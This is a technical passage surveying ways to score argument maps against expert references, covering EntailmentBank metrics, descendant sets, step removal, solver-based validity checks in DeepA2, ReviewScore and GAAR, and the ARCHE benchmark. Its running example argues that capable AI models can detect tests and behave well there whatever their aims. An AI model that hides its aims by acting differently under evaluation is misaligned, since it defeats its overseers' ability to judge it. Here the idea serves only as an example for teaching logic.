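A different approach pairs the intermediate conclusions in two maps by what supports them. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) used it for EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 expert-written trees that explain the answers to school science questions. A typical step combines "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" with a rule about light hitting reflective objects to conclude that a mirror reflects light. The trees average about three such steps.

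The leaves of a tree are the premises that nothing else in the tree supports. In Expert B's map these are p, q and s. To pair intermediate conclusions, the program finds the leaves beneath each one. It then pairs each conclusion in the model's tree with the reference conclusion that has the highest Jaccard similarity to it, which is the number of leaves the two conclusions share divided by the number that lie beneath at least one of them. Map M's r and Expert B's r both rest on p and q, so their similarity is 1, and the program would pair them even if the two maps worded r quite differently.

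After the pairing, Dalvi and colleagues compute four scores.

- The leaf score is F1 over the leaves.
- The step score is F1 over the steps. A step is correct only if it has exactly the same inputs as its counterpart in the reference.
- The intermediate score is F1 over the intermediate conclusions. A conclusion is correct if its BLEURT similarity to its partner is above 0.28.
- The overall score is 1 if every leaf, step and intermediate conclusion is correct, and 0 otherwise.

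Dalvi and colleagues checked the BLEURT threshold on 300 pairs that people had scored. BLEURT accepted 88% of the true matches and rejected 80% of the false ones. That is better than its record on argument summaries would suggest, perhaps because the pairing step has already ruled out most of the wrong pairs.

They tested a fine-tuned T5 model with 11 billion parameters, giving it only the correct leaves, the correct leaves mixed with distractors, or a whole corpus to search. The figures are percentages.

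| Input | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Intermediate F1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct leaves only | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| Leaves and distractors | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| Whole corpus | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |

The model is old, but its pattern of errors is still useful. With distractors present, it found most of the right premises but got fewer than half of the steps right. The overall score also depends heavily on the size of the tree. In the test with distractors, it was 79% for reference trees with one step and 18% for trees with two. The model got only three of the 169 trees with three or more steps completely right. An all-or-nothing score would be almost useless for essays, because a map with 30 independent items, each with a 95% chance of being right, has only a 21% chance of being entirely right.

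Dalvi and colleagues treated the reference tree as the only valid one, apart from changes in the order of its parts. They thought this reasonable because a model given so few sentences would rarely find another valid tree. But in their error analysis, about a quarter of 50 trees that the program had marked imperfect were valid, most often because the same premises can be arranged in several ways. In their example, which has the same structure as the maps of Experts A and B, the reference goes from three premises to the conclusion in one step, while the model combines two of them first and then adds the third. The model's tree gets 100% for its leaves and 0% for its steps.

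In another sample of 50 trees, made from the correct leaves, human raters judged 58% to be fully correct, compared with 35.6% under the automatic score. With only 50 trees, the 95% interval for the human figure is about 44% to 72%, so the automatic score was clearly too low but the size of the gap is uncertain. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) still used the same scores and evaluation code, which keeps results comparable but repeats the error.

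On the invented argument, the leaf F1 scores against Expert A's map are 1.00 for Expert B, 0.67 for M and 0.40 for N, which is the right order, but the step F1 is 0 for all three. With Expert B's map as the reference, the leaf scores stay the same because A and B have the same leaves. M's step F1 rises to 0.50 because its first step is correct, but the two experts' maps still score 0 against each other. Pairing by shared support helps a grader recognise a step only when both maps contain it.

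Pairing by leaves has two further weaknesses for argument maps. First, the grader has to match the leaves before pairing the steps, and any mistake in the matching affects the pairing. EntailmentBank avoids this because its leaves are numbered sentences, which a program can match exactly. Second, a missing premise can cause a conclusion to be paired with the wrong one. M's conclusion c rests on p, q and u, so it shares two of four leaves with Expert B's c and two of three with Expert B's r. By this rule M's c would pair with r. EntailmentBank avoids this mistake for the main conclusion, which the model receives as input, but it could still happen to any conclusion lower down in a large map.

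### Counting support at any distance

If p supports r and r supports c, then p supports c indirectly. A grader can add all such indirect links to both maps before comparing them. Expert B's four links become six, because p and q now also link to c. Expert A's three links don't change, and all three are among B's six. Expert B therefore has a precision of 3/6, a recall of 3/3 and an F1 of 0.67 against A. Map M gets 0.44 and map N gets 0.40, so expert B now ranks first.

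The result is different when Expert B's map is the reference. Expert A still scores 0.67, but M scores 0.83. M includes r and matches five of the six direct and indirect links in B's map. Expert A's map skips r, so it misses the three links that begin or end there.

The score against Expert A's map also measures less than it seems to. Every link in A's map ends at the main conclusion, c, so the map has no other structure for a model to get right. Because nearly every claim in any map ultimately supports the main conclusion, a matched premise gets its link to c almost automatically, as the passages in the tax opinions did.

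*Annotating Argumentative Structure in English-as-a-Foreign-Language Learner Essays*, by Putra, Teufel and Tokunaga, addresses a related problem that arises when a student essay states the same point twice. One annotator may attach a premise to the first statement and another may attach it to the repetition. The two maps then share no link, even though the annotators read the essay in the same way. Putra and colleagues infer the missing links. For each annotator, they calculate the share of drawn links that also appear among the other annotator's drawn or inferred links, then average the two shares. Because they only look for matches to drawn links, an inferred link can raise the score but cannot lower it.

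With A's map as the reference, applying this rule to indirect support gives Expert B 0.63, N 0.42 and M 0.33. All three of A's links exist in B's map, directly or indirectly, but only one of B's four links exists in A's. With Expert B's map as the reference, M gets 0.75 and A gets 0.63. Exempting indirect links from the penalty doesn't help with the direct links to and from r, which A's map can't contain.

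As a compromise, Kirschner, Eckle-Kohler and Gurevych proposed giving a link a full point if the other map connects the same two claims directly, half a point if it connects them through two links, a third of a point for three, and so on. Averaged over both directions, the scores against A are 0.46 for Expert B, 0.42 for N and 0.17 for M. The order is right, but B leads N by only 0.04, and a correct map gets less than half a point because it writes out one extra step.

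Putra and colleagues also offer two measures that use larger units than links. One compares whole paths, which match only if every claim along them is the same. A path from p through r to c therefore doesn't match a direct link from p to c. Expert B scores 0.25 against A on this measure, lower than on direct links. Brena and colleagues compare only the start and end of each path.

The other measure compares descendant sets. A claim's descendant set contains the claim itself and everything that supports it, directly or indirectly. In Expert B's map, the set for c contains c, p, q, r and s. In Expert A's map, it contains all of these except r, so A's map recovers 4/5 of B's set for c. A's map also recovers all of B's sets for p, q and s, which contain only the claims themselves, and none of the set for r. The average over B's five claims is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.8)/5 = 0.76. In the other direction,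 B's map recovers all of A's sets, which gives 1.00. The final score is the mean of the two, 0.88.

This works better than counting links. With Expert A's map as the reference, Expert B scores 0.88, M scores 0.60 and N scores 0.47. With Expert B's map as the reference, Expert A scores 0.88, M scores 0.76 and N scores 0.42. The other expert ranks first in both cases because r affects only two sets, its own and the one for c, which it enlarges slightly.

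Putra and colleagues tested their measures against human judgement, which few researchers in this area have done. Crowd workers saw two pairs of maps and chose the pair whose maps were more alike. Each pair consisted of two annotators' maps of the same essay, and the 20 essays gave 190 comparisons. About 5,100 judgements remained after the researchers removed the fastest and slowest. The simple link-based measure correlated best with the votes, at 0.71, and the distance-based measure of Kirschner and colleagues came close, at about 0.67. The versions based on paths and descendant sets did no better than the simple one.

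This is weak evidence against descendant sets as a grading tool. The workers saw only numbered nodes and arrows, so they could judge whether two maps had similar shapes but not whether they made the same argument. Every node was a sentence from the essay, so no map contained an unstated step like r. Expert raters who could read the claims might prefer a different measure, but nobody seems to have tested this.

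### Removing unmatched steps

The most direct remedy is to take r out before comparing the links.

1. Match the claims in the two maps.
2. In both maps, find every intermediate conclusion that has no match in the other.
3. Delete each of these and link its premises directly to whatever it supported.
4. Compute link F1 on what is left.

Removing r from Expert B's map links p and q directly to c and turns the map into Expert A's. Unmatched leaves such as u and k stay in place and count as errors, because they add premises that the reference lacks rather than dividing the same argument differently. The table compares this score with the others.

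| Score | B against A | M against A | N against A | A against B | M against B | N against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links | 0.29 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Direct and indirect links | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Descendant sets | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Unmatched steps removed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Step removal is the only score here that gives both experts full marks. It also ranks M and N in the same order against either reference. M scores slightly higher against B than against A because r has a match in B, so step removal keeps it and gives M credit for a first step it got right.

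The scores against A in the last row equal the leaf scores from EntailmentBank's method. Once r is removed, every link in every map runs from a leaf to c, so the score depends only on whether the map has the right leaves. When the reference has a single step, a perfect score doesn't measure how well the model put the argument together.

### What tolerance costs

A score that ignores harmless differences between maps will also ignore some errors. Suppose a model copies Expert B's map but replaces r with the claim that capable models have bad aims. This claim doesn't follow from p and q, and the author never suggests it. But step removal deletes it because it matches nothing in B's map, and deletes r because it matches nothing in the model's map. The two maps are then identical, and the model gets full marks.

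A model can also raise its score by putting all its claims in one chain, with p supporting q, q supporting r, r supporting s and s supporting c. Two of those links are wrong, since p is no reason to believe q and r is no reason to believe s. But the chain links every claim, directly or indirectly, to every later one, so it includes all the correct links.

A model could also collapse its map by attaching every premise directly to the main conclusion. Lenz and colleagues use this as their baseline for building argument graphs, and they consider it unsuitable for complex texts. For example, a reference map might have 12 premises in groups of three, where each group supports an intermediate conclusion and the four intermediate conclusions support the main one. A flat map of the same 12 premises leaves out the intermediate conclusions.

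| Map | Reference | Direct links | Direct and indirect links | Descendant sets | Unmatched steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Expert B | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| False claim in place of r | Expert B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Single chain | Expert B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Flat map | Map with 12 premises | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Every tolerant score in the table misjudges at least one map. Counting indirect links scores the chain above Expert A. Descendant sets give the chain and the flat map the same score as Expert A, to two decimal places, largely because so many of the sets contain only a single premise. Step removal penalizes the chain, whose claims all have matches, but it gives full marks to the flat map and the map with the false claim. A model could also add any number of meaningless steps between p and c without lowering its step-removal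 score.

These errors already appear in model output and are not just tricks a model might learn to raise its score. Dalvi and colleagues looked at 100 steps from imperfect trees. Among the invalid steps, 41% repeated one of their premises, and 47% drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In the sample of 50 imperfect trees, about 20% had the correct leaves but invalid steps. For a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model chose the right sentences, but on the way to the answer "no" it concluded that the person outside can see the person inside.

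About 25% of the trees in the same sample were valid but had been marked wrong by the program. A score based only on leaves would therefore have corrected the marks of about 12 valid trees and given full marks to about 10 invalid ones. That may still be an improvement, but a much smaller one than correcting the valid trees alone would be.

Two conditions make step removal safer. A grader should delete a step from the model's map only if a rater agrees that it follows from the claims beneath it and doesn't just repeat one of them. The false claim that replaced r then stays in the map, and the model's score against Expert B falls from 1.00 to 0.29. The grader should also delete a step from the reference only if the text doesn't state it. The invented text never states r, so Expert A's map isn't penalized for leaving it out. But if an essay states four intermediate conclusions and a model's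 map contains none of them, the map is missing part of the essay's argument, and the model should lose credit for the links that depend on those conclusions.

The grader should report the number of deleted steps and the plain link F1 beside the tolerant score. A large gap between the two scores shows that the tolerant score depends heavily on the deletions. A rater can then check whether the map is just coarser than the reference or has left out the reasoning.

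The second condition also limits how much tolerance the score provides. Brena and colleagues' middle measure, which lets paths run only through unstated steps, is close to this condition, and it raised kappa by only 0.01 over direct links. The annotators of those opinions disagreed mostly about how the stated passages connect. On texts like these, experts would still score well below 1 against each other even if a careful grader removed every step that the conditions allow.

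## Checking whether the premises imply the conclusion

Map M differs from Expert B's map by one claim and its link, so it gets a high score from matching, even though c doesn't follow from r and u. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once, can find this fault without a reference map. But a person or a language model first has to translate the claims into logic, and an error in the translation can make the result wrong.

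### From sentences to a verdict

The check has four steps.

1. Translate each claim into first-order logic, a notation for things, their properties and words such as "every", "not" and "if". Keep a key that records what each symbol stands for.
2. Take the premises of an inference and add the negation of its conclusion.
3. Run a solver on these formulas.
4. Read the result. If the formulas contradict each other, no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so the inference is valid. If they can all be true, the inference is invalid, and the solver can usually supply a counterexample.

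The invented argument uses four properties that a model can have: it is capable, it can tell tests from real use, it behaves well in tests whatever its aims, and its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about its aims. The symbol ∀x means "for every model x", and the arrow means "if … then".

| Claim | In logic |
|---|---|
| p | $\forall x\,(\text{Capable}(x) \rightarrow \text{Tells}(x))$ |
| q | $\forall x\,(\text{Tells}(x) \rightarrow \text{Behaves}(x))$ |
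| s | $\forall x\,(\text{Behaves}(x) \rightarrow \text{SaysLittle}(x))$ |
| c | $\forall x\,(\text{Capable}(x) \rightarrow \text{SaysLittle}(x))$ |

To test Expert A's map, suppose that c is false. Then there is a capable model, m, whose good behaviour in tests is strong evidence about its aims. By p, m can tell tests from real use. By q, it will therefore behave well in tests whatever its aims, and by s, its good behaviour is only weak evidence about them. This contradicts the assumption about m, so A's map passes. Both steps of Expert B's map pass in the same way.

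The first step of map M passes, but the second fails. Nothing in r or u rules out a capable model that behaves well whatever its aims and whose good behaviour reveals a lot about them. A reader who objects that no such model could exist is relying on s, which M leaves out. The solver treats "Behaves" and "SaysLittle" as unrelated symbols until a premise connects them.

Map N passes as well. Its premises are p and "if p, then c", and c follows at once.

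The solver checks the formulas correctly, but the formulas can misstate the claims. If a translator used one symbol for "behave well whatever their aims" in q and another in s, Expert A's map would fail the check. Using one symbol for two different claims can make an invalid argument pass. A translator can also choose the wrong quantifier. "Capable models can tell tests from real use" could mean every capable model or most of them, and the argument is valid only on the first reading. For example, suppose 6 of 10 capable models and 14 other models can tell, but only those 14 behave well. Then most capable models can tell, and most models that can tell behave well, but no capable model behaves well.

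### DeepA2 and the effect of pooling

Betz and Richardson used a solver in DeepA2 in 2021. They trained a small language model (T5 with 770 million parameters) to write reconstructions together with formulas, and scored the output with separate sets of metrics for their two goals, systematic correctness and exegetic adequacy.

| Systematic metrics | Exegetic metrics |
|---|---|
| No premise repeats the final conclusion | The reasons and conclusions the model picks out are separate, verbatim quotations |
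| No premise occurs twice | Quoted reasons resemble the matching premises (BLEURT) |
| No conclusion occurs twice | Quoted conclusions resemble the matching conclusions (BLEURT) |
| Some inference uses every statement other than the final conclusion | F1 for finding the text's reasons |
| Share of steps that fit the inference rule they name | F1 for finding the text's conclusions |
| The premises imply the final conclusion | F1 for whether the text states the final conclusion or leaves it implicit |

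Map N would pass every systematic test that applies to it, because it repeats nothing, uses both its premises and is valid. Only the exegetic metrics could detect that it omits q.

Betz and Richardson built each synthetic test text from a valid argument, sometimes leaving out premises or adding irrelevant sentences, so every text had a valid reconstruction. They tried 16 ways of chaining the subtasks. The three they describe in detail gave valid reconstructions for 72% to 73% of texts. Keeping the best result from all 16 chains for each text gave valid reconstructions for virtually every text.

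Pooling was almost bound to do this. If each chain had an independent 72% chance of success, all 16 would fail about once in 700 million texts. The chains were not independent, but generating many candidates and selecting the valid ones will still tend to produce valid arguments, whether or not they are the author's. Reconstructions whose final conclusion differed from the intended one were still valid 68% of the time. Betz and Richardson take this as a sign that their model copes with texts that allow several readings. Some of those conclusions may have been reasonable readings, but a valid argument for something the author never concluded would also count toward the 68%.

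The check was also tested on arguments known to be valid, and it recognised 92.7% of them. So a failed check doesn't prove that a map is bad, at least with a translator this weak.

### A loop that rewrites until the solver passes

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) extracts the premises of criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers to find criticisms that rest on false ones. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reconstructs each criticism as an argument and translates it into logic, and the solver tests it. If the argument is invalid or circular, the model tries again. If it is valid, the model translates the formulas back into English, and a judge compares the result with the original criticism. If the result is unfaithful, the model also tries again, for up to ten rounds.

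| | Single attempt | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89.5% | 100% |
| Faithfulness, rated by people from 1 to 5 | 2.91 | 4.47 |
| Passed both checks | 36.9% | 93.5% |

Translating back into English makes the logical structure easier to see and lets the judge read what the solver tested. If the first translation changed a premise's meaning, the new English version has the changed meaning too.

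People measured a large gain in faithfulness, but one of the paper's own examples shows that the loop can lose part of an argument. A reviewer complained that a paper left open whether a model can break unfamiliar problems into parts and what makes it combine the partial answers correctly. The single attempt included both complaints but lacked a connecting premise, so it was invalid. The version from the loop is valid, and *ReviewScore* presents it as faithful, but it asserts only the complaint about breaking problems into parts. The other complaint appears only inside a conditional, as one of two failures that would each be enough for the conclusion. Map N loses q in a similar way, because the conclusion follows without it.

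### GAAR

In their 2026 paper, Ryu and colleagues extended this engine to create GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction). They had found that the older engine often distorted arguments from politics, law and everyday debate by turning inductive arguments into deductive ones. One version of GAAR's prompt therefore describes how to reconstruct deduction, induction, analogy and abduction (inference to the best explanation), and another covers 60 more specific schemes.

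GAAR also replaces the single question about faithfulness with separate tests of accuracy, completeness and parsimony. After the validity check, the solver removes premises the conclusion doesn't need.

A judge compared the methods by reading pairs of reconstructions and choosing the more faithful one in each pair. The last column gives each method's win rate against GAAR with four argument types, excluding ties.

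| Method | Valid (%) | Wins on faithfulness against GAAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 40.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 39.2 | 32.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, prompted | 59.2 | 44.6 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning, prompted | 51.7 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, prompted | 60.8 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 at highest effort, prompted | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Older engine from *ReviewScore* | 100 | 21.4 |
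| GAAR, 60 schemes | 100 | 46.5 |
| GAAR, four types | 100 | – |

All of the older engine's reconstructions are valid, but it has the lowest win rate in the table, so validity alone doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction. Its good ratings on peer reviews didn't carry over to general arguments, although the two studies also measured faithfulness differently.

GAAR's advantage over the prompted models is less certain. The validity figures are consistent with a sample of 120 arguments, and with at most 120 comparisons, a win rate of 44.6% has a 95% interval of about 36% to 54%. So it isn't clear that GAAR is more faithful than its base model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking) given a single prompt. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort is practically level with GAAR. The loop mainly improves validity.

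Even the validity figures are not quite comparable. GAAR's loop rewrites each reconstruction until it passes the solver, so its 100% is largely a result of the design. GAAR's internal check also has the model add any premise the proof still needs, while the check on the other models' reconstructions allows no additions or changes. The second rule is right for grading, because a translator that repairs a map hides the fault the check is supposed to find.

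### How far the human checks go

A human expert examined 209 of GAAR's translations into logic and found 207 correct (99.0%, with a 95% interval of about 97% to 99.7%). But GAAR writes the premises and their formulas in the same response, so it can word the premises to fit the formulas. The prompted models' reconstructions were translated afterwards under a different prompt, and Ryu and colleagues report no human check of those translations, so some of the failures in the table could be translation errors.

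An expert also agreed with 89.5% of the judge's choices between reconstructions, but the appendix gives no sample size. The unrounded value, 89.47%, equals 17/19, so if the sample was small, its size must have been a multiple of 19. The expert examined three kinds of comparison. If there were 19 of each, the total would be 57 and the interval would be about 79% to 95%.

Both engines, the translator and the judge all used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their base model. Judges tend to favour text from their own model, so GPT-5.2's 48.8% may be too low. This bias can't explain the older engine's 21.4%, because Claude wrote both reconstructions in that comparison.

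GAAR's worked example also contains the kind of errors the expert was looking for. The source text argues that we allow contraception, that abortion is no different because it too prevents the development of a potential human being, and that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill. In the first round, the model used one symbol for both "we allow" and "we should allow", which erased the difference between what we do and what we should do. The judge flagged this, and the model used two symbols in the next round. The model also translated a premise that the pill is similar to early abortion as the claim that it has "the morally relevant property". The solver then pruned this premise because the proof didn't use it, so the final version doesn't mention the pill.

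### Pruning and other gaps in the solver check

GAAR tests every combination of premises, starting with the smallest, to find the minimal sets that imply the conclusion. It keeps any premise that belongs to at least one such set. If M's author added s, the leaves of the map would be p, q, s and u. The only minimal set would be p, q and s, so the solver would remove u.

Minimal sets also show which premises jointly support a conclusion. In another of GAAR's examples, a text against mandatory vaccination gives four considerations that support its conclusion together, and separately appeals to an expert's opinion. The four considerations form one minimal set and the appeal forms another, so the solver keeps both.

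But a bare conditional can make the author's real reasons look unnecessary. If N also included q, the solver would find that p and k are enough and delete q. A grader should therefore use pruning only to flag possible faults, never to remove a claim that the author gives as a reason. Testing whole maps is also slow, because 30 premises have over a billion combinations. Testing one step at a time keeps the number of combinations small.

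The code published by Ryu and colleagues passes any map whose premises include a claim and its negation, whatever the map concludes, because contradictory premises imply everything. Running the solver on the premises alone would reveal the contradiction. The code also labels an argument invalid whenever the solver fails to prove a contradiction, even if the solver stops without an answer, as sometimes happens with first-order logic. Those inconclusive results need a separate label.

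### Any argument can pass

The main objection to scoring validity is that a mapper can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Premise k in Map N is an example. GAAR explicitly allows this, since its templates for induction, analogy and abduction all end with such a conditional.

These conditionals are common in its output. The appendix prints four valid reconstructions from the dataset, and 13 of their 33 premises are conditionals that lead from earlier claims to the next one. One is that if animal experimentation saves human lives, then we should not ban all animal testing. A validity rate of 100% may therefore show little more than that the engine always supplies the missing conditional.

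Validity rose from 26% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B to 95% for a version of the same base model trained on these reconstructions. But the judge preferred the ordinary model's reconstructions in 64% of comparisons, so the trained model's reconstructions were no more faithful to the texts.

Conditionals of this kind are sometimes appropriate. The textbook chapter *Implicit premises* discusses an argument that some people leave school unable to read, so schools need a more comprehensive literacy programme. Adding "if some people leave school unable to read, then we should implement" such a programme makes the argument valid. It also makes explicit the step from a fact to a recommendation, which a critic would want to examine. *Hidden* (2010), a conference paper on unstated premises, accepts the risk of making even clearly invalid reasoning valid. It separates the hidden premise from its ground,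 and a map could likewise record the conditional separately from the principle behind it.

#### Scoring faithfulness separately

GAAR tests faithfulness as well as validity, which should catch N, since N is incomplete without q. Faithfulness feedback clearly helps in general. Without it, the engine won only 25.3% of comparisons against the full version, and with the older single criterion it won 38.2%. Removing just one of the three new criteria made little difference, with win rates of 46% to 49%.

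But one of the judge's rules encourages bare conditionals. The judge inside the loop must reject any general principle broader than the author intended, and its prompt suggests replacing the principle with a conditional about the particular case. In the contraception example, GAAR first wrote that if two practices share the morally relevant property and we allow one, we should allow the other. The judge objected that this would also cover abstinence. The conditionals in the final version cover only contraception and abortion. They are safer as a report of what the author said, but they omit the general principle, which a critic could test against other cases. The same rule could turn s, which applies to any model, into a conditional about only capable models.

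#### Detecting bare conditionals

A solver can also identify bare conditionals. Let P be the premises a mapper already has, joined together, and let X be the premise the mapper adds. With ⊢ for "implies",

$$P \wedge X \vdash c \quad \text{exactly when} \quad X \vdash (P \rightarrow c).$$

Any premise X that completes the argument therefore implies the conditional "if P, then c", so that conditional is the weakest premise that could complete it. If the conditional also implies X, the two are equivalent, so X adds nothing beyond the conditional.

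In map N, P is p, and k is "if p, then c", so the test flags k. In Expert A's map, P is "p and q". The conditional "if p and q, then c" doesn't imply s, because the conditional is true whenever p is false, even if s is also false. The test therefore correctly passes s.

A flag alone should not lower the score, since the conditional version of the embryo argument would also be flagged. A sensible rule is to withhold credit for a flagged conditional only when the map also omits a stated reason for the same conclusion, as N omits q.

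*ReviewScore* dealt with a related problem by giving trivially true premises less weight. This weighted average brought the models' scores little or no closer to the human ones than judging the premises one by one did, and people and models disagreed about which premises were trivial. It also wouldn't help with N, because k is far from trivial. Someone could accept that capable models recognise tests and still doubt that we learn little from their good behaviour.

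#### Checking each step

DeepA2's validity metric and GAAR both test whether the starting premises imply the final conclusion, a test that can miss a bad step in between. The table compares this test with checking each step separately, and includes two bad maps from the discussion of granularity. One replaces r in Expert B's map with the claim that capable models have bad aims, and the other puts all the claims in a single chain.

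| Map | Starting premises imply c | Valid steps | Bare conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | yes | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Expert B | yes | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Model M | no | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Model N | yes | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| False claim in place of r | yes | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Single chain | no | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The map with the false claim passes as a whole because p, q and s imply c regardless of the intermediate claims. Both of its steps fail when checked separately. Checking each step could therefore replace some of the judgments that a human rater had to make under step removal. It would not catch a step that merely repeats a premise, since every claim implies itself, so the grader has to test for repetition separately.

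Checking each step doesn't help with N, whose only step is valid, but it does catch a bare conditional that a model has split in two. If N went from p to some irrelevant claim and from there to c, each step would need its own conditional, and the test would flag both.

### Inductive arguments

Xie (2020) uses the term "reconstructive deductivism" for making inductive arguments valid by adding an implicit premise. The conclusion then follows from the premises, and the remaining question is whether they are true. This can be convenient for a grader, who can apply the same test to every argument and gets a list of claims to dispute.

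The conversion can make a reasonable argument look worse than it is. Suppose all 50 models in a sample recognised a test, and an author infers that models of this kind generally do. The evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. The valid version needs the premise "if these 50 recognised the test, then models of this kind generally do", which could be false if the sample was unusual. A critic who points this out has refuted a premise, although the author never claimed certainty. Adding "probably" to the conclusion helps, but the solver then treats "probably true" as one more symbol and can't check whether 50 models are enough. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a textbook chapter that argues against deductivism, warns that the wish to make arguments clear and cogent can distort them.

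An alternative is to label each step by its type of reasoning and judge it by the standard for that type. *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* articles. Ten language models had to turn each introduction into a tree whose steps were deductive, inductive or abductive. Each step paired two kinds of premise, such as a general rule with a case that falls under it, or an observation with background knowledge that explains it.

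ARCHE has no expert reference maps. Step accuracy is the share of steps whose conclusion follows from the premises under the labelled type of reasoning. Three language models decide this by majority vote, because no solver can check whether an inductive step is reasonable. Coverage is the share of the source paper's core concepts, usually eight to ten, that appear in the accepted steps. The table shows six of the ten models tested.

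| Model | Step accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| o3 | 35.6 | 60.5 |
| Grok-3 | 33.1 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 24.2 | 69.7 |
| Grok-4 | 22.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8 | 24.3 |

Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, but across all ten models the two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5. Without the two weakest models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the correlation is about −0.5. There may be a trade-off among the better models, but eight models are too few to establish it.

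The accuracy scores also depend heavily on formatting, because a step with an invalid pair of labels counts as wrong regardless of its content. The judges accepted between 57% and 63% of GPT-4o's correctly formatted steps, depending on the type of reasoning, compared with 15.8% of all its steps. Li and colleagues think that formatting errors show a failure to grasp the types of reasoning, but unfamiliarity with the labelling scheme could produce the same errors. Some expert reasoning doesn't fit the scheme either. Expert B's two steps each combine a rule with a case, so they fit, but Expert A's single step has three premises and doesn't.

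The panel of judges matched human verdicts more than 88% of the time. The main text lists the judges as o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the appendix lists GPT-4o instead of Claude, so it is unclear which models were on the panel. Either way, the judges were also among the models being tested.

Coverage is a weak substitute for comparing claims with a reference map. It is based on whether the names of concepts appear, so a conditional and its converse get the same score. But step accuracy still needs some measure of coverage alongside it, because a model could get perfect step accuracy by writing down one safe inference and leaving out the rest of the paper.

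### When the text's own reasoning fails

If an author's argument is invalid, a faithful map of it should fail the solver check. One of GAAR's examples is the argument that if there were no objective moral absolutes, cultures would diverge widely on moral issues, and they do diverge widely, so there are no moral absolutes. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because cultures might diverge for other reasons even if moral absolutes exist. A mapper who adds a premise to make the argument valid hides the author's mistake.

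GAAR checks for fallacies before reconstructing an argument. If it finds a formal fallacy like this one, it skips the solver check and leaves the argument invalid. Ryu and colleagues compared the full engine with a version that had its fallacy handling switched off. The judge preferred the full engine in 74% of comparisons on texts with formal fallacies, 67% on texts with informal ones and 56% on texts with none. They instructed the judge to penalise premises that repair a fallacy, which is right for grading maps of fallacious texts but accounts for part of the difference.

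Detecting fallacies automatically is harder than this test suggests, because GPT-5.2 inserted the fallacies on purpose, and those in ordinary essays are rarely so clear. The argument about moral absolutes could also be abductive, with the absence of absolutes offered as the best explanation for the divergence. GAAR's template for abduction would then add a conditional that makes the argument valid. The same three sentences can therefore produce a valid or an invalid map, depending on how the engine first classifies them.

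DeepA2's model is meant to reconstruct every argument as valid, but when different chains produced conflicting reconstructions of a text, the original argument was more likely to be invalid. Classifiers trained on such indirect signs beat the random baseline by only about 10%, too small an improvement for grading individual maps.

An expert reference map gives better evidence. A grader can run the solver on both maps and give credit when the verdicts agree at corresponding steps. If the expert left a step invalid because the author's reasoning fails there, a model would get credit for reproducing the gap but not for repairing it. This works only if the expert left the gap on purpose. An expert might instead have omitted a premise that seemed too obvious to write down, so experts should mark each invalid step as the author's mistake or their own omission. In the argument about moral absolutes,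 two experts may still disagree about whether the author made a mistake or offered an explanation.

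## Using several expert maps at once

If two experts disagree about whether an author made a mistake, grading against only one expert's map treats that expert as correct. With both maps, a grader can see the disagreement but still has to turn two comparisons into one score. The grader can average the scores, take the highest one, merge the maps into a single reference, or weight each claim by the number of experts who include it.

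### Averaging the scores or taking the best

The table applies the first two rules to the invented argument. The last two rows show a model that copies Expert A's map exactly and one that draws a hybrid containing every claim and link from either expert's map.

| Map | Claim F1, average | Claim F1, best | Link F1, average | Link F1, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
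| Model N | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Copy of A | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Hybrid | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Averaging rewards a map for resembling every expert's map a little. That is reasonable if the experts' maps differ only through small slips, but it can favour a map that no expert would draw. The hybrid has a higher average link score than an exact copy of either expert's map, even though p and q appear in it twice as reasons for c, once directly and once through r.

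Taking the best score ranks the copy first. It rewards a model for committing to one expert's reading, which is what a grader wants when an essay has two defensible readings. But it ignores what the experts agree on. Both include s, yet M's best claim score would still be 0.80 if Expert B alone had included it. A careless model can also get a good score by matching one careless expert.

The best score also tends to rise with the number of references, even if the model's map doesn't change. Suppose a model's scores against different experts are normally distributed with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of two scores will average about 0.66, and the best of five about 0.72. A benchmark that uses the best score therefore needs the same number of expert maps for every essay.

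### Merging the maps

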